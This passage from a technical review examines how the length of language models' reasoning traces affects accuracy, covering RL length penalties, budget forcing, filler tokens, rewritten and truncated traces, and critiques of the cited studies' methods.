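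$A(N)$ is the chance that the final answer is right. At each step, the language model can set up the wrong sub-problem, with probability $T/C$, or solve it incorrectly, with probability $T/(NM)$. $M$ measures the model's ability as the number of additions at which a single step would be certain to fail. $C$ is a constant for the hardest problems covered in training, and $\alpha$ is another constant, set to 1 here.

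For example, take 24 additions, with $M = 30$ and $C = 2{,}400$:

| Steps | Additions per step | Chance that a step is right | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 19.8% | 20% |
| 2 | 12 | 59.4% | 35% |
| 6 | 4 | 85.8% | 40% |
| 12 | 2 | 92.4% | 39% |
| 24 | 1 | 95.7% | 35% |

Accuracy peaks at six steps, although each step is most reliable when there are 24. Doubling the language model's ability to $M = 60$ moves the peak to three steps and raises accuracy there to 63%. Doubling the number of additions to 48 instead moves the peak to nine steps, where accuracy is only 14%. So the best number of steps increases with the difficulty of the problem and decreases with the model's ability.

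Accuracy declines on the right-hand side only because the 1% chance of setting up the wrong sub-problem stays the same however small the steps are. Without that risk, accuracy would keep rising with the number of steps, towards about 45%. The formula also has no term for noticing and fixing a mistake. Wu, Wang and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as further ways of splitting up a problem, but a step that catches an earlier error should raise the chance of a right answer, whereas every extra mistake-prone step in the formula lowers it. The formula therefore fits step-by-step calculation better than the long traces of reasoning models, which contain a lot of checking.

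#### Evidence for a best length

The researchers tested the theory by training small GPT-2-style transformers to do sums with a chosen number of additions per step. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. The best number of steps was higher for longer sums and lower for transformers with more layers.

Next, they used RL on a model that had learned solutions of mixed lengths for sums with 24 additions. The model shifted towards solutions with 5 steps, which were right 96% of the time, compared with 68% for those with 24. Their theory predicts this, since rewarding right answers should lead a model to whichever length is most accurate. But 5 steps was the shortest length they report for this test, so the result doesn't show that RL would avoid solutions that are too short.

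The experiments on ordinary language models used Qwen2.5 models and the hardest level of MATH, with 60 solutions of varied length sampled for each question. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter one. For the smallest model, harder questions tended to have a longer best length, with a correlation of 0.57 across 100 questions.

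This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the small transformers. Each model's best length was chosen using a limited number of samples on only 30 questions, so the estimates are somewhat noisy. The study also counted steps, not tokens, and a larger model may do more in each step. The models had no special training in long reasoning. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning models, including a distilled one with only 7 billion parameters, had longer best lengths than ordinary instruction-tuned models. More capable models may need fewer steps than less capable ones with similar training, but this isn't a general rule about reasoning models.

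#### Best length and usual length

Laber and colleagues found that distilled models of very different sizes used about the same number of tokens in their correct answers. They measured how much the models wrote, while Wu, Wang and colleagues estimated how much would have been best, so the finding doesn't contradict the theory. The models shared a teacher, R1, which could explain the similar lengths. The smaller models may also have copied steps that were too big for them.

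Wu, Wang and colleagues warn against this kind of training. In their experiments with sums, a 6-layer transformer trained only on solutions of the best length for its size outperformed a 9-layer one trained on mixed lengths. The conference version, *When More Is Less* (2026), argues that RL can partly correct a mismatch between solution length and model by adjusting the length.

### Training models to write different amounts

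Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, came closer to an experiment on length in reasoning models. They took three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and gave each several rounds of RL from the same starting point, varying how strongly the training penalised long responses. One of their reward formulas, from a method called ALP, was

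$$\text{reward} = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \beta \cdot \text{length} \cdot \max(\text{acc}, 1/G)$$

The first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Acc" is the share of right answers among the $G$ attempts at that question, so the penalty is strongest on easy questions. Raising $\beta$ makes the trained model write less.

In many of the comparisons, accuracy was highest at a middle length. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version with no length penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The pattern also appeared with two other kinds of penalty and on programming tasks.

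Nohara and colleagues used their 1.5-billion-parameter model to rule out some simple explanations for the decline. The decline remained when they doubled the token limit in the tests to 64,000, so the longest answers weren't failing just because they were cut off. The pattern was also the same when they compared the models after equal GPU time instead of equal numbers of training steps. But the drop on AIME 2024 amounts to about one and a half of the contest's 30 problems, and on the harder AIME 2025, the two Qwen3 models kept improving up to the longest lengths tested. The 4-billion-parameter one rose from 13.3% to 21.5%. This fits the idea that the best length is longer for harder problems.

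#### The most common answer keeps improving

Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 or 64 answers to each question and checked whether the most common one was right. The share of questions where it was right generally kept rising as reasoning got longer, even after the accuracy of individual answers had levelled off or begun to fall. Longer reasoning also made the models give their most common answer less consistently.

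A made-up test with five questions shows how this can happen. A model that writes short traces gets three of the questions right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. A model that writes long traces gets four questions right 60% of the time and the last one 10% of the time. Overall, the short-trace model's answers are right 58% of the time and the long-trace model's 50%. But the long-trace model's most common answer is right on four questions, compared with three for the short-trace model.

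Which model is better therefore depends on how many attempts a user can afford. The table assumes that the attempts are independent and that the right answer needs more than half of the votes:

| Attempts per question | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 55% |
| 25 | 60% | 68% |

The most common of 64 answers is the result of a 64-way majority vote, so Nohara and colleagues' results suggest that a user who takes many votes should prefer longer traces than one who asks only once. A developer who chose the length penalty using only single-attempt accuracy could end up with a worse model for voting. But if the long traces use twice as many tokens, the user gets only half as many votes from the same number of tokens. In the example, ten short attempts would be a better use of tokens than five long ones.

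Hägele and colleagues had earlier compared attempts by the same model and found that longer attempts were less consistent but about equally accurate. Nohara and colleagues found that training a model to write more can also have this effect. Neither result shows which part of the longer reasoning makes the answers less consistent.

### Training with a tight token limit

Nohara and colleagues chose a limit that fewer than 10% of attempts reached at the start of training. Many developers use tighter limits to save compute, and these can have a much larger effect on how a model reasons.

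Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens and gave no reward for attempts that reached the limit before answering. They compared it with the original model on AIME at several token limits. The trained model scored 34.8 percentage points higher with a limit of 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower with a limit of 64,000. Its average answer used about 5,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the original. Two other small models showed the same reversal.

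Some of the gain at 4,000 tokens came from the model learning to finish its reasoning in time. The original model almost never reached an answer within that limit. When the researchers cut off its reasoning there and made it answer, its accuracy rose by 8.9 points on AIME and 56.2 points on GPQA Diamond. The AIME increase was much smaller than the gain from training, so RL had also taught the model to reason more compactly.

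The loss at long lengths depended much more on how training treated unfinished attempts than on the flaw in GRPO. In a similar experiment with an 8,000-token limit, switching to Dr. GRPO made almost no difference. When the researchers made the model answer at the limit during training and scored that answer, the loss nearly disappeared, but so did the gain at short lengths.

They also fine-tuned the original model on two sets of its own correct answers, each answer with at most about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. In one set, the model had finished reasoning by itself, and in the other, the researchers had cut off longer reasoning and made it answer. With a budget of 64,000 tokens in the test, the original model scored 78.8%, the one trained on reasoning that ended by itself scored 83.0%, and the one trained on cut-off reasoning scored 40.4%. Only the fall to 40.4% is larger than the margin of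 error.

Short traces therefore don't necessarily teach a model to stop too early, but traces that end abruptly apparently do. However, naturally short traces tend to come from easier questions, so the models also trained on different material. A cleaner test would compare natural and cut traces of the same length on the same questions.

The harm also depends on the task. A version trained with an 8,000-token limit wrote less than half as much as the original on GPQA Diamond and lost only 2.2 points. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it wrote less than a quarter as much and lost 1 point. A short trace can come from an efficient model or from one that has learned to stop early on problems that need more work, and testing at a single token limit may not distinguish the two.

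### Making a finished model stop or continue

Researchers can change the length of one model's reasoning traces as it writes them, rather than training several models. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to do this, called budget forcing, in *s1*. To shorten a trace, they ended the reasoning and made the model answer. To lengthen it, when the model generated a marker to end its reasoning, they replaced the marker with "Wait", which usually led the model to continue.

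The model s1 is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. Making it keep reasoning when it would have stopped raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%. The gain was only two problems out of 30, but it was striking for such a simple method, and many people took it as evidence that a model could improve just by thinking for longer.

*It's Not That Simple* (Guojun Wu, 2025) examined the two parts of budget forcing separately: cutting traces short and adding "Wait" to extend them. Most of the apparent benefit of length came from cutting traces short, which lowered accuracy even in models not trained on long reasoning. Adding "Wait" was much less reliable. With one "Wait", s1 solved a problem it had previously missed. With two, it solved a different one but got the first wrong again, and with more than four its accuracy fluctuated. In other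 models the answer usually didn't change. A distilled R1 model with 32 billion parameters kept the same answer about 98% of the time, and its accuracy stayed at 77.8% after one and two additions.

#### The decline after further additions

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the method to produce even longer reasoning in three small distilled R1 models. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model normally used 385 tokens and got 82.2% right. Repeatedly adding "Wait" raised its accuracy to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, then lowered it to 70.3% at about 16,000. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and on harder mathematics.

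Their explanation is that continuing makes the model's answers more varied. They illustrate it with answers spread along a line in a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, where the reward is another bell curve, with variance $\sigma_r^2$, centred on the right answer. If the two centres are a distance $d$ apart, the average reward is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2)}} \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2)}\right)$$

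This is highest when $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2 = d^2$. If the model's answers centre on a wrong value, some extra spread helps because a few of them land near the right one, but too much spread puts most of them far from it. Ghosal and colleagues found that answers became far more varied as the traces grew. They call the early gains an illusion because the added spread makes the model more likely to hit the right answer without improving the model itself.

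The spread plausibly explains the decline, but not all of the early gain. The model was already right 82% of the time on GSM8K, so its answers to most questions must have centred on the right one. When $d$ is close to zero, extra spread can only lower accuracy in the formula. The 5-point rise therefore probably came partly from the model correcting real mistakes. Nohara and colleagues' results also suggest that longer reasoning can move the centre of the answers closer to the right one as well as spreading them out, although that study changed length through training.

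Ghosal and colleagues' evidence supports their practical advice better than their explanation. With about 16,000 tokens on GSM8K, splitting the budget into separate attempts and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by about 10 points over a single normal attempt. Using the same budget to make the model continue by adding "Wait" lowered accuracy by about 12 points. For these models on these problems, extra tokens are better used for separate attempts than for continuing one. But the study tested only three models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, and all three had learned to reason by imitation.

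#### What a forced length shows

When an experiment cuts reasoning traces short at a token limit, raising the limit can improve accuracy only because the model gets to finish, even if it wouldn't benefit from reasoning longer than it normally does. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and 8,000 on hard ones, and needs all of them to answer correctly. Under a 4,000-token limit, it fails every hard question. Raising the limit to 8,000 improves its accuracy, but raising it to 16,000 has no effect because the model already finishes within 8,000.

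Forcing a model to continue tests what happens after it would normally have stopped. RL rewards traces that end where the model chooses, so the model may get little practice at continuing from a finished answer. The text it writes after researchers insert "Wait" can therefore be worse than text it would have written unprompted. In Setlur and colleagues' e3 experiments, a model trained to make use of long traces benefited more from extra tokens than one that researchers forced to continue. Zavidnyi and colleagues added "Wait" up to four times when running their model trained with 4,000 tokens. The model wrote more, but its accuracy on AIME with a 64,000-token limit didn't change, so the training had affected more than the decision to stop.

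An experiment that forces a model to reason for a set length can measure the effect of that intervention very well and still provide little evidence about whether the length the model chooses by itself is sensible. If forcing a model to write another 4,000 tokens makes its answers worse, that is a good reason not to force it. It doesn't show that a 12,000-token trace the model wrote by itself would have been better at 8,000, because the model may have written more in response to a harder question or after finding a mistake worth fixing.

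### Larger budgets and biased judgments

Most of these experiments use mathematics or programming, where extra steps can plausibly correct an error. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) asked whether more reasoning also reduces biases in judgment. Psychologists often attribute biases in people to quick, intuitive thinking, which slower reasoning can override. If reasoning models work similarly, larger reasoning budgets should make them less biased.

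Kraishan gave seven models 30 descriptions of management decisions, covering six biases. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Each description came in a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias, and the models answered by choosing an option on a scale. The score for each was

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average choices with and without the trigger, and $n$ is the number of options. The factor $k$ is +1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. On an 11-point scale, moving from option 5 to option 7 because of an irrelevant number gives a score of 0.2.

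Larger reasoning budgets didn't reliably reduce the size of the biases in any model. Anchoring averaged 0.16 and persisted at every level of reasoning. The framing effect ran in the opposite direction from the one in people, and three other biases also leaned opposite to people's in all seven models. Reasoning models did no better than similar models without reasoning, and their biases were on average 0.031 larger (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). Typical scores were around 0.25 to 0.30 in size, so the interval makes a large average benefit from reasoning unlikely.

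The evidence about longer reasoning is much weaker, because requesting a larger budget often didn't make the models write much more. Kraishan recorded the average number of reasoning tokens they actually used:

| Model | 1,024 requested | 4,096 requested | 8,192 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
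| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

The service that relayed the requests converted the budget for GPT-5.1 into an effort level, and all three requests produced about the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the smallest budget. An eightfold increase in the requested budget therefore raised actual reasoning by at most 42%. Kraishan accounted for this by comparing the biases with the tokens each model actually used, but this can't show the effect of 8,000 tokens of reasoning. With only five descriptions per bias, the study could also have missed a modest improvement in any single bias.

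A few hundred tokens of reasoning can improve accuracy on other tasks. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), switching from minimal to normal reasoning used an average of 477 tokens and raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, from 20.1% to 41.4%. The short traces in Kraishan's study are therefore not enough to explain the lack of improvement. The models may not have treated the irrelevant number as something to correct. Asking them to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring on all five relevant descriptions, but only by 0.015 on average, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

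## Experiments that match, cut or rewrite reasoning traces

A longer trace usually differs from a shorter one in content as well as length. It might include another check or a second approach, or make the same points in more words. Experiments that set only the length can't show which of these differences matters, so researchers have padded traces with empty text, compared attempts that follow the same method, rewritten traces in more or fewer words, and cut off their endings.

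### Longer worked examples

*The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) made an influential claim that length itself helps. It predates reasoning models, when users often put a few solved examples in the prompt. The researchers had GPT-4 lengthen the reasoning in such examples, then gave them to GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 78.8% with one set of examples and from 64.7% to 70.1% with another. Without any examples, adding "you must think more steps" to the instruction raised accuracy from 64.1% to 76.1%. When the researchers put an error into each example, accuracy on arithmetic hardly changed. They concluded that the length of the reasoning mattered more than whether it was correct.

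But the longer examples also differed in content. Jin and colleagues lengthened them by explaining words in the question, repeating the question, restating the situation so far, writing an equation and checking the answer. The last two are useful methods that GPT-3.5 could copy. They also reported results for whichever number of steps worked best on each test, which favours the longer examples. Even so, longer examples lowered accuracy in three of the sixteen comparisons.

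The errors were also mild. One example contained the equation 10 + 8 = 48, but the next sentence gave the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48. But on problems that involve tracking a coin through a series of flips, a single error often disrupted the whole chain of reasoning.

### Text with no reasoning in it

If extra tokens help simply by giving a model more computation before it answers, meaningless "filler" tokens should help too. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a transformer with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item was a short row of digits, and only the last digit of each sum counted. The model couldn't solve the task when it had to answer immediately, but it reached 100% accuracy with a row of dots before the answer. The model can use each dot to add one pair of items, so it can work on all the pairs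 in parallel.

The model learned to use filler only because its training data also included traces that wrote out the sum of every pair in a fixed order. Traces in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most reasoning, weren't enough to teach it this. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on standard tests.

Newer models do gain something from filler text. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer 907 fairly easy competition maths problems without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300, and repeating the problem five times worked equally well. With up to 12,000 tokens of real reasoning, the model solved about 91%, so filler gave roughly an eighth of the gain from reasoning. Very large amounts of filler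 often made models worse. On a set of arithmetic problems, filler that counted to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that the benefit of filler varies widely by task. Filler raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. On questions that required it to recall two facts and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. As the filler got longer, gains levelled off and then declined.

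They also looked at the network's internal state to see what it was computing. With filler, the intermediate values of a calculation were spread across the filler tokens, but they appeared in the same order from earlier layers to later ones as when the model answered immediately. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. To check that the model was using what it had computed over the filler, they copied the internal state at those tokens from one question to another. On questions that added a number to a recalled fact, the model then gave the answer to the question the state came from about 13% of the time.

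This is roughly what the theory of written steps predicts. A dot contains no intermediate result for the model to build on, so filler gives the model more room for parallel work without letting it do more steps in sequence. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer can't solve problems outside TC⁰ even with a large amount of filler, but can solve some of them with enough written steps.

Extra tokens can thus help even without any content, but the models in these tests weren't allowed to write any reasoning. A reasoning model with a long trace has already written out the main steps, so more text might not help it.

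### Attempts that follow the same plan

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid tested whether a model's answer is more accurate when it follows the same plan but writes more. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times and looked for pairs of attempts in which a model used the same plan but wrote at least 1.5 times as much in one as in the other. A Qwen model read the traces with the numbers hidden and decided whether the plans matched.

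Matching attempts by plan as well as by question removes differences in method. On the same question, a model might factor an expression in 2,000 tokens on one attempt and work through every case in 8,000 on another, and the second method might go wrong more often for reasons unrelated to its length. This design also avoids the main problems with the experiments on worked examples, because the model wrote both attempts by itself and nobody added a new technique to the longer one.

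The correlation of −0.25 that disappeared after matching came from one model, Qwen3-4B. The table shows how much more accurate the longer attempts were on MATH, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. As a check, Wang and Reid repeated the matching with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge.

| Models | Plans matched by Qwen | Plans matched by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
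| DeepSeek's distilled R1 models | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

For the independently trained reasoning models, the difference between longer and shorter attempts is too small to matter in practice. Longer attempts did better for DeepSeek's distilled models, which is puzzling because other groups' models with the same base, teacher and training recipe showed no such gain. Longer attempts also did better on GSM8K for models without reasoning training, by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B. On MATH, the result for these models depends on which judge is used, so it's unclear whether extra text helped or hurt them.

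Wang and Reid then had a model label the purpose of the extra text in each longer attempt, without telling it which attempts were right. Restating and elaborating were about equally common whether the longer attempt beat the shorter one or lost to it. Checking was more common when the longer attempt won, in both the distilled and the independently trained models. This suggests that checking helps and restating doesn't, but it's still a correlation, and an attempt that is going well may be more likely to reach a check.

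Matching plans also excludes some of what long reasoning can do. If a model's first approach fails and it tries another, its plan probably no longer matches that of a short attempt, so the pair is left out of the comparison. In Setlur and colleagues' e3 experiments, trying several approaches was an important reason longer traces helped. The near-zero difference is therefore good evidence that using more words for the same plan has little effect, but it isn't good evidence about the effect of giving a model room to change its plan.

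### Rewriting a trace

Wang and Reid also rewrote traces from four models into concise and verbose versions with the same calculations and intermediate results. A concise version might contain "6 + 8 = 14", while the verbose one says in a sentence that someone has six toys and gets eight more. The researchers hid the numbers in both versions and had the model answer after reading one of them.

The verbose versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. In 25 of 32 combinations of model and test, they did better under at least one of two methods for checking that the rewrites were equivalent. This count is inflated because 20 of the combinations had two chances to come out positive. If verbosity had no effect and each result was equally likely to be positive or negative, about 16 to 21 combinations would be expected to come out positive at least once. The effect varied a lot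 between models. On the coin problems, the verbose version raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 16 points and lowered Qwen3-30B's by 21.

The quality of the writing may matter more than its length. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, gained 0.6 points on GSM8K from verbose versions it wrote itself and 4.1 points from versions written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. But Qwen's versions were generally longer, so the comparison doesn't fully separate quality from length.

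In a harsher version of the test, the researchers replaced every number with a placeholder, and the advantage of verbose text roughly tripled. They take this as evidence that the prose itself carries useful reasoning. That is true in a limited sense, since a concise trace made up mostly of equations has almost nothing left without its numbers. But the result is weak evidence of how much verbosity helps when the numbers are present.

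#### Padding compared with reasoning

A simpler experiment in the same study tests length more directly. Wang and Reid started from correct solutions to GSM8K problems and had Qwen3-32B rewrite them at several lengths. Six models then read a version with the final step removed and gave an answer.

- A version averaging 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points compared with no reasoning.
- A version averaging 285 words added another 33 points for Mistral-7B, which had reached 48% with the short version. It added only 2 for Qwen3-30B, which had reached 97%.
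- Padding the short version with irrelevant text, to about 119 words, changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Only Mistral-7B gained significantly.
- A version with 139 words of actual reasoning beat the padded one by 2 to 25 points in every model.

Once a model has the main steps, empty text adds little or nothing, but more explanation can help weaker models considerably. However, on StrategyQA, a test of common-sense questions, the longest version lowered accuracy by about 4 points for two of the four models tested.

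Replacing a correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. This does not necessarily contradict Jin and colleagues, who put their errors in solved examples of other problems. A model can copy the style of such an example without using its numbers, but it is much harder for it to ignore an error in the solution to the problem it has to answer.

The two studies also disagree about shortening. When Jin and colleagues merged steps in the worked examples, accuracy fell to about what it was without examples. Wang and Reid compressed models' own traces from 300 words to about 27 and found no detectable loss. The longer text had already produced the results that the summary kept, so their finding doesn't mean that the models could have reasoned in 27 words to begin with.

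### Training on rewritten traces

Researchers have to train a model on shorter traces to find out whether it can learn to reason in fewer words. In *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026) did this with two Polish language models that had no earlier reasoning training. They took about 22,600 problems in mathematics, programming and science and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the traces in three ways, leaving the questions and answers unchanged. One version summarised the reasoning. Another used childlike language and replaced details and calculations with vague phrases. The third kept the logic but explained it at greater length.

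They trained a separate copy of each model on each version, then tested the copies on new problems of the same kind:

| Training traces | Average tokens of reasoning | 8-billion-parameter model | 11-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.6% | 62.4% |
| Original | 2,600–2,900 | 37.4% | 67.1% |
| Summarised | 400–450 | 35.2% | 52.9% |
| Simplified | 3,700–4,000 | 30.5% | 49.7% |
| Lengthened | 9,900–10,900 | 30.9% | 70.1% |

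The simplified traces were about nine times as long as the summaries, but the larger model did slightly worse overall after training on them. On the mathematics problems, it scored 28.5% with simplified traces, 27.6% with summaries and 57.7% with the originals. Extra text without the calculations therefore seems to have helped very little. The lengthened traces kept the calculations, and the larger model scored 66.7% on mathematics after training on them.

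The smaller model did best on mathematics with the summaries, though it got only 13% right. The lengthened traces lowered its average over six tests from 49.4% to 34.9%. Langner and colleagues conclude that larger models can make use of verbose reasoning that smaller ones can't. A simple theory of the best length would predict the opposite, but two models are too few to establish a pattern. The two also differed in base model and training settings, including a learning rate nearly six times higher for the smaller one.

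The models may not have been trained on the full lengthened traces. Training used sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, but the average lengthened example, including its question and answer, had more than 10,000. If the training software cut off the excess, as is common, many examples lost the end of the trace and the answer. That could help explain the smaller model's decline, though it would make the larger model's improvement more surprising.

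The study also looks for properties of the training text that predict model performance, and finds several perfect rank correlations. With only four versions of the text, a perfect correlation has a 1 in 24 chance of arising at random. Six of the 108 correlations in the main table are perfect, and chance alone would produce four or five on average.

### Cutting correct traces short

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues tested how much of the end of a reasoning trace a model could do without. They gave four reasoning models 210 maths problems, three times each, and kept the 1,880 traces that led to a right answer. They split each trace into steps at paragraph breaks and at words such as "Wait" or "Therefore". Then they cut the trace after various steps and made the model answer without further reasoning.

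If a trace has $N$ steps and $k^*$ is the earliest cut that gives the right answer, its redundancy is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

A 50-step trace that gives the right answer when cut after step 10 has a redundancy of 80%. To check whether the results depended on each model being given its own trace, the researchers also gave the shortened traces to an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, and told it to use only the reasoning shown. The table gives the average redundancy.

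| Model | GSM8K, own answer | GSM8K, outside judge | MATH, own answer | MATH, outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 58% | 69% | 58% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 60% | 91% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 68% | 34% | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91% | 34% | 91% | 31% |

When the models answered for themselves, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight cases, at least half of the traces needed only their first step. Redundancy was lower on harder problems, but it was still 46% to 85% at the hardest level of MATH.

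Some traces were much longer than necessary. On an easy problem about the domain of a logarithm, DeepSeek-R1 needed only its first step but wrote 85 more, rederiving the result and questioning what "log" meant. However, on a problem about converting numbers between bases, it needed all 45 steps.

Qwen3's redundancy falls from 91% to about a third with the outside judge. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at extracting answers from text in its own style. Qwen3 may also work out or remember the answer without the rest of the trace. The experiment can't rule this out because the earliest cut comes after the first step, so the models are never tested without any reasoning. This is a particular concern for MATH, which has been public since 2021. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could answer 80% to 90% of problems from MATH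 and similar older sources without reasoning, regardless of their difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised many of them. If the same is true of these four models, a one-step result shows only that the question didn't require reasoning, and isn't evidence that the model reasons wastefully on questions that do.

#### When a removable step is still useful

A reasoning step can be useful even if removing it from a finished trace wouldn't change the answer. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and its first answer is right on 80 of them. It then checks every answer, corrects 12 of the 20 wrong ones and leaves the right ones unchanged. Of the 92 correct traces, 80 would have been correct without the check, so the check looks redundant in 87% of them. But removing it from all the traces would lower accuracy from 92% to 80%. The model can't skip only the unneeded checks, because the wrong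 answers can't be identified in advance.

Counting only correct traces also leaves out attempts in which the model reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. Those attempts would be the clearest evidence that further reasoning does harm.

The measure may also overstate redundancy because it uses the first cut that gives a right answer, even if the next cut gives a wrong one. Suppose a 50-step trace needs all 50 steps, but a forced guess at any earlier cut has a 5% chance of being right. If the guesses are independent, the measured redundancy would average 63%. Real guesses at neighbouring cuts are probably similar, so the error should be smaller. The researchers could avoid it by finding the point after which every cut gives the right answer.

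Zhai and colleagues also removed steps one at a time. By this test, fewer than 9% of steps were necessary in every model. But if a trace states every result twice, removing either statement has no effect, so no step counts as necessary even though the model needs one statement of each result.

A test of early stopping shows that these results are hard to act on. The researchers cut off DeepSeek-R1's MATH traces when two steps in a row ended with the same number. This simple rule removed 68% of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often restated an intermediate number before finishing the calculation. A better rule might reduce accuracy much less, but it would have to identify when the model can stop without seeing the rest of the trace.

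#### Accuracy by length

The same study sorted each model's MATH attempts, right and wrong, into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93% in the third and fourth shortest groups and fell to 44% in the longest. R1-Distill-7B's accuracy fell from 91% to 24%. Zhai and colleagues describe the relationship between length and accuracy as essentially flat for Qwen3. Its accuracy was 93% in the shortest group and 84% in the longest, but it reached 100% in the second group and fell to 69% in the ninth. Each group has only 45 attempts, so individual figures are uncertain by several percentage points.

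These comparisons mix easy and hard questions, which could produce much of the decline. A token limit may also have contributed. The researchers report a limit of 8,192 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1's longest attempts averaged about 4,500 words of mathematics, so some could have reached it. Qwen3's longest attempts averaged about 8,900 words, too long for that limit, so it apparently didn't apply to all the models in the same way. The contrast between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 may therefore partly reflect how the researchers collected the traces.

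### Whether answer-only rewards ever favour stopping

Zhai and colleagues argue that rewarding a model only for right answers causes redundancy. In their mathematical model, a problem requires $K$ successful steps. At each point, the reasoner can try to advance, which succeeds with probability $p$, write something that makes no progress, or stop. The reward is 1 if it has at least $K$ successes when it stops and 0 otherwise, regardless of length. They prove that any optimal strategy has an infinite expected number of steps.

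The theorem is false if the reasoner can tell when a step has succeeded. It could then keep trying until it has $K$ successes, which always earns the full reward and takes $K/p$ steps on average. For example, if a problem needs one success and each try has a 50% chance, the average is two steps. The proof uses such a strategy to show that shorter ones aren't optimal, but omits the fact that its expected length is finite. The error comes from treating the number of successes as unaffected by the decision to stop, although the set-up lets that decision depend on what has happened so far.

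A version of the claim holds for a reasoner that can't recognise success. Every extra try raises the chance that it has succeeded at least once, so the reward always favours one more. But the benefit shrinks quickly. In the same example, five tries give a 96.9% chance of success and ten give 99.9%. An eleventh would add about 0.05 percentage points, which is probably too little for ordinary training to detect. Real models fall between the two cases because they can recognise some right answers but not all.

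The theorem also assumes that a failed step never does any harm, so it can't explain the experiments in which accuracy rose and then fell. When Ghosal and colleagues repeatedly made a small model continue reasoning on GSM8K, for example, its accuracy ended up below where it had started. Such declines are possible if extra reasoning sometimes spoils right answers. Suppose it corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. If a model has 50 right answers out of 100, continuing corrects 5 and spoils 1. If it has 90, continuing corrects 1 and spoils about 2, so even a reward based only on the answer favours stopping.

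It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that a reward based only on the answer doesn't penalize extra text that has no effect on the answer. Such a reward allows overthinking but doesn't require it, and how much a model writes depends on other features of its training. This claim also fits the variation in redundancy between models better than a theorem that implies they should all reason for as long as they can.

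Zhai and colleagues recommend that developers always add a penalty for length or an equivalent limit. A penalty would discourage useless text, but it can also discourage checks that only occasionally matter. In the example with 100 problems, checking corrects 12 answers, which raises the average reward by 0.12. If each check takes 500 tokens, a penalty above 0.24 per thousand tokens would outweigh that gain and train the model to stop checking.

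## What the content of a trace shows about rigour

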